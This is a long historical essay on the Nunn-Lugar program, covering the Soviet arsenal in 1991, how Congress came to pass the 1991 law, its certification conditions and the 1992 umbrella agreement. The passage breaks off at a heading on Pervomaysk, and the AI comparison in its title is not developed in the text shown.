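# The Nunn-Lugar Program: Paying to Secure a Former Rival's Weapons, and Whether Rivals Could Do the Same for Runaway Military AI

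## What was the Nunn-Lugar program, and what danger did it answer?

Under the Nunn-Lugar program, the US Defense Department paid to secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet Union. Congress created the program in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. Its sponsors were Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. It began with $400 million, which the Pentagon had to find in its existing budget. By 2012 Congress had authorized just under $9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). The program has officially been called Cooperative Threat Reduction since 1993.

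The money went at first to four of the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All four had long-range nuclear weapons on their soil. Ashton Carter, who ran the program in the 1990s and later became Defense Secretary, called the Soviet collapse the first disintegration of a nuclear nation, according to the Department of War's news story *Carter* (2016).

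### Warheads, missiles and material

A warhead is the explosive device. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomber or submarine that carries it. Fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, makes a nuclear explosion possible and is the hardest part of a bomb to produce. Strategic weapons have long-range delivery vehicles and could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Tactical weapons, such as artillery shells, depth bombs and short-range missiles, are for use on or near a battlefield. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) puts the line between the two at a range of 5,500 kilometers.

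Destroying a missile doesn't dismantle its warheads. A crew can cut up a missile in the open while foreign inspectors watch. Under a 1987 treaty, Soviet crews had already eliminated 1,846 intermediate-range missiles by cutting them up, blowing them up or test-firing them. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), an official Pentagon history, describes the American teams who went to check. But technicians remove the warheads first and put them into storage. Officials call the removal deactivation, so a "deactivated" warhead in an official tally may still be intact. By the autumn of 1994, crews in Ukraine had taken 700 warheads off 86 missiles, but the missiles were still in Ukraine and only 360 warheads had reached Russia.

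Russia dismantled the warheads in its own plants. Robert Norris, in *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (1992), gives a rate of about 1,500 warheads a year, a figure he got from both a Russian deputy minister and the director of the CIA. At that pace, dismantling the weapons then in service would have taken eighteen years. The fissile material left over could still be used in another bomb unless someone guarded it or turned it into reactor fuel.

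### The arsenal in late 1991

Nobody outside the Soviet military knew exactly how many warheads there were. Norris, an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used a figure of 27,000 operational weapons. He thought the true total could be 30,000 or more, because the army had withdrawn thousands more that it had probably not yet dismantled. De Andreis and Calogero, using CIA and Russian ministry data, estimated 32,000 for mid-1993. A year later, the Pentagon put Russia's stock at about 25,000. A reasonable estimate is therefore 30,000, give or take several thousand. Soviet officers said that every warhead had a serial number and that they could track each one. Outsiders could not check this, and could not have noticed if a few dozen warheads went missing.

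Norris's estimates for January 1992 break down as follows.

| Country | Strategic | Tactical | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8,750 | 12,000 | 20,750 | 77% |
| Ukraine | 1,750 | 2,275 | 4,025 | 15% |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 | 5% |
| Belarus | 100 | 725 | 825 | 3% |
| All four | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 | 100% |

The strategic weapons alone would have made Ukraine and Kazakhstan the world's third and fourth nuclear powers, each with more warheads than China, France and Britain combined. A CIA list from September 1991 shows 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), which published the list, presents it as proof that the risk was greater than the public knew, but the difference was small, since Norris's published figures already came to 3,250.

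By January 1992 the arsenal was also spread across fewer republics. Tactical weapons had apparently been kept in all fifteen Soviet republics. The army removed them from Armenia and Azerbaijan before August 1991 because of ethnic fighting, and from the Baltic states soon after.

The Soviet breakup divided the 43rd Rocket Army, which had 35,000 men and more than 1,300 warheads at bases in Ukraine and Belarus. Within a year, its missiles were in two countries and its command center was in a third. Harahan describes thousands of officers, soldiers and family members asking for transfers home, and hundreds of warheads piling up in the army's depots because the Soviet system for keeping them safe had split along the new borders.

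The Soviet Union also had the raw material for more warheads. A Soviet official said in 1991 that the country had made well over 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, and Norris gives an estimate of 120 tons of plutonium for weapons. NTI's *The Nunn-Lugar Vision* (2012), a brochure from the nonprofit that Nunn later led, estimates that this was enough for 60,000 more warheads.

The chemical stockpile came to about 40,000 tons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). One depot, at Shchuch'ye in Russia, held nearly two million shells. The biological program was covert, and its figures are the poorest for any part of the arsenal. The *Fact Sheet* says only that the biological capability was "large", while NTI mentions smallpox ready for loading on missiles.

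### What people were afraid of

In the Senate, Nunn and Lugar warned of "seizure, theft, sale or use" together. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better fences, for example, can make theft harder, but they don't support a physicist who might sell his expertise because he can't afford food.

Theft was the danger that money could most directly reduce. Soviet nuclear security had relied on the secret police and the isolation of whole cities much more than on protection at individual sites. In 1994, the US Embassy in Moscow reported "holes in the fence" at nuclear facilities. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, guards went months without pay and some deserted their posts, while power cuts disabled alarms and cameras. Warheads were better protected than fissile material. They were kept in special bunkers under troops separate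 from those who would fire them, reportedly on sensors that sounded an alarm if anyone moved them. Experts told Congress in 1996 that Russian facilities lacked accounting procedures for fissile material, without which a site cannot tell whether any uranium is missing.

Preventing theft takes ordinary equipment and a good inventory. For fissile material, this meant fences, sensors, locks and record-keeping, which the Americans called material protection, control and accounting. Warheads had to be moved to fewer and better depots and guarded on the way. The United States supplied armored blankets, storage containers and safer rail cars. Securing transport was urgent because the withdrawals put thousands of warheads in transit in early 1992.

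In December 1991, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their 25,000 to 30,000 weapons, as many as 250 could still escape their control. The National Security Archive calls this a prediction, but Cheney's figure of 99 percent was a guess with no evidence behind it.

Unauthorized launch worried the specialists less. According to several Soviet accounts, all strategic weapons had permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code from higher authority. Many of these weapons probably also had sensors that let the warhead arm only after the acceleration and weightlessness of a real flight. Most tactical weapons probably had locks too, though some of them were old. The claim that all tactical weapons had them comes from the Soviet military's own newspaper. The CIA judged in September 1991 that controls were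 generally adequate short of a crisis such as a countrywide civil war.

That is a large exception for a country that had just been through a coup attempt. Carter said that command and control is a human system and cannot stay sound while the society around it falls apart. Locks delay the use of a stolen weapon. Norris thought a group that stole a strategic warhead would find it very difficult to set off, "though not impossible over the long run".

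This mainly required a political agreement to keep a single chain of command, which the successor states reached in December 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, would hold the launch authority, and the presidents of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus would each have a veto for as long as weapons remained on their soil. The Nunn-Lugar program helped pay for taking the warheads off the missiles, which physically prevents a nuclear launch regardless of who is in command.

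The prospect of new nuclear states called for a different remedy, since a government has time and engineers that thieves lack. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the US Secretary of State that Russia was considering a trick to disable the missiles in the other three republics, in which its technicians would swap a small component during routine maintenance. The United States tried to persuade the three governments to give up the warheads, ship them to Russia, and destroy the missiles, silos and bombers left behind. Aid could make such a bargain more attractive, but the governments still had to agree to it.

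Norris had good reason to see little danger of a dozen nuclear states replacing one. Russia had nearly all the sensitive plants, including every plant for enriching uranium or making plutonium, so a republic that kept its warheads would have struggled to maintain them. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian missile specialist, wrote in 1994 that the warheads had a permitted life of twelve years and that Ukraine would end up paying Russia to take them. But Kataev was arguing Russia's side, and a state could have used the time before its warheads expired to learn to build new ones.

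The last danger came from the people who worked on the weapons. The CIA reportedly estimated that 900,000 people in the former Soviet Union had clearance to work with nuclear weapons in some way. Only about 2,000 knew weapons design in detail, and another 3,000 to 5,000 had worked on enriching uranium or making plutonium, so these specialists were few enough to pay. In July 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister told Yeltsin that staff at the country's two weapons design laboratories had not received that month's salaries. Two years later the head of a parliamentary subcommittee wrote that nuclear specialists were "driven to desperation".

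Weapons scientists received research grants and civilian jobs so that they could earn a living without selling their knowledge to a foreign buyer. These measures are the hardest to judge because, although an inspector can count missiles and inventory uranium, nobody can inventory what a person knows or prove that a grant stopped a sale.

### Who did what

At first the Defense Department paid for everything and borrowed experts from other agencies. The budgets for fissile-material security and for the science center in Moscow moved out of the department in fiscal year 1996. The Congressional Research Service dates the full handover of money and management to fiscal 1997, after which there were three programs.

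The Defense Department kept responsibility for transporting and storing warheads, destroying delivery vehicles, building a plant to destroy chemical weapons, and securing dangerous pathogens. The Energy Department, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, took on the job of securing fissile material at Russian civilian, naval and weapons sites. It spent about $6.4 billion on this and similar work elsewhere between 1993 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). The State Department negotiated the legal agreements, managed the science centers in Moscow and Kyiv that gave grants to weapons scientists, and helped with border and export controls.

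The agencies' responsibilities overlapped. The Energy Department secured some of the Russian navy's warheads as well as its fuel, and had its own programs to find jobs for nuclear scientists.

Strictly, "Nunn-Lugar" means only the Defense Department's program, but many people use it for all three programs. The *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, from Lugar's own office, counts the science centers and the Energy Department's job schemes among the achievements. By 2012 the Defense program had totaled just under $9 billion and the three together over $13 billion, so anyone comparing costs with results has to check which programs a source includes in each.

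### Timeline

The dates for the first withdrawals come from De Andreis and Calogero, and most of the later ones from the Congressional Research Service.

- **July 1991:** The United States and the Soviet Union sign START, a treaty to cut strategic weapons.
- **August 1991:** A coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, fails.
- **November–December 1991:** Congress passes the Nunn-Lugar law, and President George H. W. Bush signs it on December 12. The Soviet Union dissolves later that month.
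- **May 1992:** The last tactical weapons outside Russia arrive there. In Lisbon, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.
- **June 1992:** Bush and Yeltsin sign the umbrella agreement, which sets the legal terms for all Nunn-Lugar work in Russia.
- **December 1994:** Ukraine joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the last of the three to do so, and START enters into force.
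- **1996–97:** The Energy and State Departments take over their parts of the work.
- **June 2002:** The G8 countries start a joint fund-raising effort, to which the United States pledges up to $10 billion over ten years.
- **2004:** The program works outside the former Soviet Union for the first time, on chemical weapons in Albania.
- **February 2005:** Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agree in Bratislava to speed up security work at Russian nuclear sites.
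- **May 2009:** Lugar attends a ceremony for the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye.
- **October 2012:** Russia declines to renew the umbrella agreement.
- **June 2013:** The agreement expires. A narrower one lets work on nuclear materials continue, without Russia's Defense Ministry.
- **2014:** Russia annexes Crimea. Late in the year it refuses further American help in securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.
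- **2022:** The program is active in more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, with much of its work now on biological threats.
- **2026:** Cooperative Threat Reduction still has its own category in the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*, the budget request for the coming year.

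## Why did Congress agree to pay for a former enemy's disarmament?

On November 13, 1991, Sam Nunn dropped a $1 billion plan for Soviet aid because he didn't have the votes. Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller plan that he sponsored with Richard Lugar. The Soviet Union hadn't changed much in those twelve days, so the new support must have come mostly from changes in Washington.

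### The plan that failed

In late August 1991, days after the coup against Gorbachev collapsed, Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion of the defense budget on food and medicine for the Soviet Union. Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat, chaired the House Armed Services Committee. He argued that chaos in a country with 30,000 nuclear weapons was now a bigger threat than a deliberate Soviet attack, and he called the aid "defense by different means". Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and Senate Republican leader Bob Dole objected at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. Dole wanted any aid to come out of the $15 billion foreign aid budget. Cheney said the plan would break a 1990 budget agreement that barred Congress from shifting money between defense, domestic and international programs through fiscal 1993.

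The budget agreement was an obstacle. In September the Senate voted 69 to 28 against moving $3 billion from defense to domestic programs, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Lawmakers in both parties were already looking for a way around the spending ceilings, such as a joint declaration that Soviet aid was an "emergency".

Nunn was at a conference in Budapest that August when another participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviet leadership keep control of its weapons, and he proposed helping to convert the Soviet defense industry to civilian work. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects what participants and scholars later wrote about these months, including a 2010 case study by Paul Bernstein and Jason Wood for the National Defense University.

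When House and Senate negotiators met to settle the final text of the defense bill, the two chairmen combined their proposals. The package covered food aid, help with moving, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons, conversion of defense plants, cleanup of military sites, and training and housing for discharged officers of the rocket forces. It allowed the president to spend up to $1 billion on these programs but did not require him to spend anything. The negotiators adopted it on a party-line vote.

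The Soviet aid plan came at a bad time. The country was still feeling a recession, and on November 5 Harris Wofford, a Pennsylvania Democrat, won an upset victory in a Senate race by campaigning on needs at home. Democrats had spent weeks attacking President Bush for traveling abroad while he blocked extra unemployment benefits, and Republicans now used the same argument against the Democrats' plan. Dole's press secretary accused them of offering "a golden parachute for Communist airmen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (1991). The attack worked because Democrats had already been making the argument themselves, and some of them agreed with the criticism. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, where defense companies had laid off thousands, said the plan would be extremely hard to present to the public.

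Bush could have given the plan some protection by endorsing it, but his administration repeated only that it had "no objection" to letting the president use Pentagon money this way. That was weak support if, as the Los Angeles Times reported, Cheney and two senior White House officials had secretly negotiated the package with Nunn and Aspin. The report is hard to confirm because most later accounts barely mention the White House. The effect of Bush's silence is clearer. Dole and other Republican senators told Cheney that their party would vote against the whole $291 billion defense bill if the Soviet aid stayed in it. Democrats would then have had to supply nearly all the votes for aid to Moscow, during a recession, on behalf of a Republican president who wouldn't ask for it.

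The two chairmen had also antagonized colleagues by unexpectedly adding the plan to the bill just as negotiators were finishing. Some Democrats complained that it intruded on other committees' work. After Nunn withdrew the plan, he said colleagues in both parties had told him it was necessary but that their constituents wanted help at home. He expected to try again early in 1992 and feared that election-year politics would kill the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*.

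Aspin thought a public request from Bush would have quieted the Republicans. That may be true, but the second plan passed without one.

### Twelve days in November

A Harvard group under Ashton Carter had just finished a study that the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, had paid for. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* described how the Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons and how that control could fail if republics seceded or civil order broke down. It recommended that the United States create a program to assist whatever states emerged. Carter later recalled that the group had no audience among people in power.

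On November 19, David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter to meet Nunn and Lugar, along with William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Carter briefed the senators, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to start drafting a bill. On November 21, Nunn and Lugar invited sixteen senators to breakfast, and Carter gave his briefing again. The two sponsors published an article in the *Washington Post* the next day and took an amendment to the Senate floor on Monday, November 25.

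Nunn and Lugar attached their amendment to a minor bill that let the Pentagon give allies tanks and artillery it would otherwise have to destroy under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The amendment provided up to $500 million, all of it for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. It no longer included money to convert defense plants or retrain officers. A separate amendment by David Boren, an Oklahoma Democrat, and William Cohen, a Maine Republican, provided up to $200 million for an emergency airlift of food. The Senate also passed that amendment, by 87 to 7, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*.

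The vote only permitted the spending, and it would have had no effect unless Congress provided the money in a second law. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said that only one suitable spending bill was still moving and that the next would probably not come until February. He added a paragraph urging the negotiators on the current bill to include the money, and promised to lobby them himself.

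### What changed the votes

Nunn and Lugar later called this the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had ever experienced and gave much of the credit to Carter's analysis. The full Senate never voted on the first plan, because Nunn withdrew it, so no roll call shows who switched, although Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against it changed their votes. The evidence is what senators said in public in early November and what they said and did on the 25th, and it shows that some changed position. Dole went from threatening the defense bill to cosponsoring the amendment. Dodd and Wofford voted for it.

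The Harvard study's influence is easiest to see in the wording of the law. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Nunn summarized the study's main conclusion on the floor. The conclusion named three dangers: that the weapons would be divided among new governments in an unstable way, that someone would seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or know-how would leave the former Soviet Union. The amendment's findings list the same three dangers in almost the same words. The study had less influence on the practical measures. Help with transporting, storing and dismantling weapons was already in the plan that failed, and Carter and Perry wrote in their memoir that aides to Nunn and Lugar were working on a similar scheme before the briefing.

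The study's influence on votes is harder to establish. Sixteen senators attended the breakfast, while 86 voted yes. Carter and Perry admitted that not all the support in the room was "motivated strictly by the problem at hand", and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. Most of the people who credit the study wrote it, paid for it or sponsored the bill. Carter and Perry also misremember the date of the Senate vote and wrongly describe the amendment as part of the annual defense bill.

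Some senators had heard the same warning from Soviet officials. Four visitors from Moscow came to Washington between late October and mid-November to ask for help. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, told the Senate that a group of Soviet scientists led by Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, had made a compelling case, and that he had decided to support the plan without knowing the administration's position. But Mikhailov had addressed senators around October 24, well before the first plan collapsed, so his appeal can't explain the reversal by itself.

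The narrower purpose clearly mattered to some Republicans. Connie Mack of Florida said that cutting the retraining and humanitarian aid had made the amendment "workable and worthwhile". But the Senate voted by an even larger margin that day to fly food to Soviet cities, so opposition to food aid cannot have been why the first plan failed. Splitting the package probably helped more than removing the food, because senators could now support destroying weapons without having to defend an airlift or a training course for Soviet officers.

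Lugar was a Republican, and other Republicans joined him in backing the plan. Nine of the 23 senators named on the amendment were Republicans, including Jesse Helms of North Carolina, one of the Senate's most determined opponents of foreign aid. Helms missed the vote, and all eight senators who voted no were Republicans. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, said in the debate that having sponsors from both parties was critical to the amendment's adoption.

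The two parties also agreed to stop attacking each other over the issue. Dole complained that Democrats had been attacking Bush for helping people overseas, and said it would be unfair to criticize him for spending money the Senate had voted to give him. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator, replied that Bush should not have to fear partisan criticism on this matter, which addressed what had gone wrong two weeks earlier. Bush seems to have contributed little. The Los Angeles Times reported that the White House supported the new version, but when Byrd asked on the floor for the administration's position, Dole said he didn't know it. Nunn said he had found no opposition and no positive support.

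The truce between the parties seems to have been the most direct reason Congress agreed, and Lugar's sponsorship and the smaller package seem to have made that truce possible. The briefings gave senators a respectable reason to join it, though it is impossible to know how many would have joined without them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits years of educational work in Congress, and Carnegie had been bringing senators and arms control experts together since the 1980s. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union ceased to exist before Congress met again.

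### Foreign aid or self-defense

The objection that the money should be spent at home had nearly defeated the idea. The sponsors answered by presenting the program as defense spending. "To me it is not foreign aid, it is self-defense," Nunn said. The United States was spending $291 billion a year on defense, mainly to deter the use of weapons that the Soviets were now offering to destroy. The amendment would use about one-sixth of one percent of that. Nunn compared the choice to a television advertisement in which a mechanic held up a new oil filter and a huge bill for an engine overhaul, and told drivers they could pay now or pay later. Joe Biden, then a senator from Delaware, said that if the program worked, it would be the most cost-effective national security spending in American history.

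Several senators went further and promised savings. Byrd told his constituents, in effect, that he still disliked foreign aid but was voting for this plan because a smaller Soviet arsenal would let Washington spend less on defense and more on roads and schools. The promise was convenient because it turned the demand for spending at home into an argument for the plan. Nobody in the debate estimated how much the country would save.

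Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, made the most serious case against the plan. He accepted its goal but worried that American money would cover a cost Moscow had already agreed to pay, freeing Soviet money for new weapons. Lugar conceded that the Soviets might eventually destroy the weapons on their own, but said the plan was meant to make them do it sooner. Nunn, who had worked with Wallop on missile defense that year, told him to think of the plan as missile defense "up close", with a hammer instead of an interceptor.

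Wallop then went through the amendment's conditions for recipients, asking who would decide whether each had been met and what counted as a "substantial" investment or a "legitimate" defense requirement. Nunn and Lugar answered each time that the president would decide. Wallop also noticed that one clause could be read to mean that American taxpayers might fund replacements for the weapons they were paying to destroy, and Nunn rewrote it on the spot. Wallop suggested that the United States take ownership of the fissile material and remove it from Soviet territory, and he voted against the amendment.

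Biden, by contrast, thought the conditions were too strict. If there was a chance to dismantle the Soviet arsenal, he said, the United States should take it regardless of human rights or treaty violations. He saw little sense in treating the destruction of weapons aimed at America as a reward the Soviets had to earn. The sponsors kept the conditions, which they probably needed to hold Republican votes. Mack cited them as one of his reasons for cosponsoring.

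### What the law allowed

The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package* reported that House and Senate negotiators trimmed the funding before the final votes. The House approved the bill by voice vote.

| | First plan, withdrawn November 13 | Senate votes, November 25 | Law, December 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Share not fixed | $500 million | $400 million |
| Food and medicine | Share not fixed | $200 million | $100 million |
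| Conversion and officer retraining | Included | Dropped | Dropped |
| Maximum total | $1 billion | $700 million | $500 million |

The weapons part has its own name, the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, inside the U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991). It permitted three kinds of work:

1. destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons;
2. transporting, storing, disabling and safeguarding weapons in connection with their destruction;
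3. setting up verifiable safeguards against the spread of such weapons.

None of the $400 million was new money. The president could transfer up to that amount from the Pentagon's accounts for operations and maintenance, or from its working capital. He could not take money from anything the Defense Secretary considered essential for readiness, such as training. To keep within the budget agreement, the sponsors required the budget director to confirm that the spending counted as defense. For the airlift, they instead had the president designate the money an emergency requirement.

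Congress required the president to notify it fifteen days before committing any money and to report every quarter on what he had spent. The work was to use American technology and technicians where feasible, which also meant business for American companies. Where the president thought it appropriate, the final law also called for recipients to agree to repay the United States in oil, minerals or industrial goods.

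Before any government could receive help with its weapons, the president had to certify to Congress that it was committed to:

1. investing substantially in the destruction of its own weapons;
2. forgoing any military modernization beyond legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed;
3. not reusing fissile material or other parts from destroyed warheads in new ones;
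4. helping the United States verify the destruction;
5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. observing human rights, including the protection of minorities.

The most important words in this section of the law are "committed to", which Bernstein and Wood describe as a compromise with Helms, who wanted strict conditions. (They call Helms chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, but he was its senior Republican at the time.) The words let a government qualify on its intentions even if its conduct still fell short. Without them, Moscow would have failed immediately. Wallop noted that the United States had already found the Soviet Union in violation of the treaties on biological weapons and missile defense, and he asked whether that would hold up the aid. Nunn replied that he hoped the president would consider it carefully, and that "committed to" were the key words.

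This let the program start, but it also required every president to sign a judgment about Russian intentions. A president who disliked the program, or took the wording literally, could therefore stop it.

### Later fights in Congress

Spending started slowly. In July 1992, seven months after Bush signed the law, the government had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects, according to GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors. They found that American officials were still working out with their Russian counterparts how to handle the arsenal, and that a shortage of funds was not the problem. The transfer authority probably slowed spending too, because each dollar had to come out of an account whose managers already had plans for it. From fiscal 1994 Congress gave the program its own line in the defense budget.

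In March 1992 Nunn and Lugar visited Russia and Ukraine with two other senators and with Carter, Perry and Hamburg, on a trip that Carnegie helped pay for. Afterwards the two sponsors got authority for defense conversion, environmental cleanup and officer housing, which Nunn had dropped to get the original law passed, into the fiscal 1993 defense law. The same law raised the ceiling on transfers from $400 million to $800 million over the two years.

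Housing for former Soviet officers made practical sense because a government can't easily close a missile base if its officers have nowhere to live. The Cooperative Threat Reduction Act of 1993 limited the housing to people who had left the service because strategic weapons were being dismantled, and allowed it only where the dismantling depended on it and no other money was available. But Republicans had ridiculed the idea of such housing in 1991, and the emergency that had silenced them was fading.

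Congress supported aid more readily when it looked like defense spending. The Freedom Support Act, a much broader program of economic and technical aid debated in 1992, passed the Senate by 76 to 20 and the House by 255 to 164, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Former Soviet Union and U.S. Foreign Assistance in 1992* (2004). Only eight senators had voted against Nunn-Lugar, though the comparison is rough because the bills differed in size and content.

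*The Nunn-Lugar program*, an article in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, puts approved funding at $400 million in each of the three years after the first. Its subtitle, "No time to pull the plug", suggests the mood by the middle of the decade. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections, and the case against the program had become more specific. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called for an end to the funding. It accepted that even firm opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of an emergency effort in 1991, but argued that the emergency had passed, that few weapons had been destroyed with the money, and that housing and conversion did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

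Critics persuaded Congress to stop funding housing and conversion, but the core disarmament work survived. Conversion was easy to attack because its benefits were indirect and slow to appear, while destroying missiles fit the argument on which senators had voted in 1991. Because the sponsors had sold the program as self-defense, any part of it that looked like charity was hard to defend.

The conditions lasted longer and caused more trouble. The original law required the president to certify each recipient but didn't mention repeating the certification. The 1993 act made it annual, and the version in the U.S. Congress' *2004 US Code* (2004) bars aid to a state in any fiscal year for which the president has not certified it. The administration therefore had to affirm each year that Russia was committed to its arms control agreements, which gave opponents a regular chance to dispute that claim.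 Opponents could also block individual projects through the budget, as they did when they froze the money for a chemical weapons destruction plant.

George W. Bush's administration ordered a review of the aid to Russia soon after it took office in 2001, and concluded at the end of the year that most of the programs worked well. In *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, a report for Congress, Woolf (2002) found that most members supported the core objectives and that annual funding was around $300 million to $400 million.

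New projects halted in 2002 because the administration would not certify, as the program's conditions required, that Russia was committed to its agreements on chemical and biological weapons. Wallop had raised the same issue with Nunn in 1991, and careful drafting could no longer get around it. Neither the White House nor most of Congress wanted to end the program. Congress passed a temporary waiver, which expired within months, and then allowed the president to waive the conditions from year to year if he judged that national security required it. Each waiver meant more paperwork and another chance of delay.

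Lugar spent several years trying to get rid of the conditions. He argued, much as Biden had in 1991, that the United States had its own reasons for wanting the weapons destroyed and gained nothing by stopping the work when Russia misbehaved. Congress repealed the conditions in 2007, and by then Biden was chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

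## How were the work, the access and the checks arranged?

The 1991 law allowed the president to spend money on Soviet weapons, but American teams could not start work in Russia until the Russian government agreed to the terms. The two governments signed an agreement of fourteen short articles, known as the umbrella agreement, on June 17, 1992. They then needed a separate agreement for each kind of project, and often another on who could visit the site.

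### The umbrella agreement

The text is in the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), whose initials stand for "safe, secure, dismantlement". It put nearly all the obligations on Russia:

- Russia gave up the right to sue the United States or its contractors if their work damaged Russian property or killed or injured Russian personnel. It also took responsibility for claims by third parties. Only disputes over contracts fell outside this rule.
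- American officials and companies paid no Russian taxes on the work. They could bring equipment in and out without licenses, duties or customs inspections.
- Russia had to guard the equipment, and needed written American consent to pass it to anyone else or use it for another purpose.
- American government employees received the legal immunities of an embassy's technical staff.
- American officials could ask to examine how Russia was using the aid, "if possible at sites of their location or use", and could inspect the records.

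The United States promised little in return, and even that depended on Congress providing the money. An implementing agreement on chemical weapons, which the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva circulated, had even harsher terms. The Pentagon would not be responsible if anything it supplied was used improperly or failed, so Russia would have to deal with the consequences if, for example, an American crane dropped a crate of nerve gas shells.

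Russia had few laws of its own that it could use to oppose these terms. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe "something of a legal and regulatory vacuum", with hardly any precedents on tax exemptions or liability for foreign aid. Russia's new government was also short of money, which left it in a poor position to bargain. It liked the terms less as the years passed. *Negligence and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a law journal article, notes that Russia later rejected similar liability rules in other agreements.

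The American right to examine the aid was weaker than it looked. The words "if possible" let Russia turn down a visit to a particular site without clearly breaking the agreement, and the two sides still had to agree on procedures. The agreement ran for seven years, and either side could end it on ninety days' notice. Russia's duties on liability and taxes, which protected American contractors, would continue indefinitely after that, as would its duties on misuse, but the article on examinations would not.

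### From a request to a finished project

Under the umbrella agreement, the Pentagon and a ministry in the host country negotiated an implementing agreement for a particular job. For nuclear weapons in Russia, the ministry was usually the Ministry of Atomic Energy. The implementing agreement described the work, its sequence and the access Americans would have. Specialists from both countries then settled the requirements, such as the number and type of cranes. According to the Cato Institute, the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency chose and paid the American contractors. Contractors delivered the equipment and trained people to use it, the host country did the work, and American officials came back to check.

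Recipients got equipment and services instead of cash, mainly because this gave the Pentagon more control. An inspector can find a crane and check its serial number years later, but money sent to a ministry that can't pay its own staff is much harder to trace. Providing equipment and services also fit the 1991 law's preference for American technology and technicians.

Equipment fell from 45 percent of the aid in 1994 to less than 1 percent in 2000, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001). The recipients had said they could no longer afford to finish the work and were falling behind schedule, so in the mid-1990s the Pentagon began hiring American companies to manage it. At sensitive sites that Americans could not enter, the Pentagon often hired local contractors directly. It paid them a fixed price in stages, and an American representative had to accept each stage before they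 were paid. This was probably the program's best control, because it tied payment to finished work.

Paying in kind didn't resolve Malcolm Wallop's objection that American aid would free Russian money for new weapons. If Russia would otherwise have bought a crane, receiving one would save it the price. The Cato Institute later argued that the program had eased the Russian military's budget during the war in Chechnya. The program also produced some cash, because the recipients could sell scrap metal from the destroyed weapons. Pentagon officials were still asking in 2001 how the recipients would spend the proceeds.

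The legal protections also caused delays. Liability was a main subject in many negotiations to start projects, because someone had to pay if work with rocket fuel or plutonium went wrong. The tax exemption covered charges by "the Russian Federation or any of its instrumentalities", wording that does not mention regional or city governments. Russia was also passing new laws to fill gaps in its legal system. At Shchuch'ye, the chemical weapons depot, officials obtained the permits for an American-funded plant a year late, partly because new rules had given regional commissions a larger role.

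Contracting was slow for a different reason. Each side awarded its contracts under its own law, so a missile base in Ukraine couldn't get a crane until the order had gone through American federal purchasing procedures. Congressional committees kept comparing the money the Pentagon had committed with the much smaller sums it had spent, Harahan writes, and GAO faulted its planning and management. The recipients saw Washington announce large sums, but very little of the money reached them. By November 1994 Ukraine's defense minister was asking for more direct aid.

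The two governments signed an extension of the umbrella agreement on June 15 and 16, 1999, just before its seven-year term ended. The umbrella agreement also came to govern the Energy Department's work on fissile material, according to the agreement reprinted in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006). A dispute over liability or taxes could therefore threaten the Energy Department's projects as well as the Pentagon's.

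### Pervomaysk, 1994 to 1996

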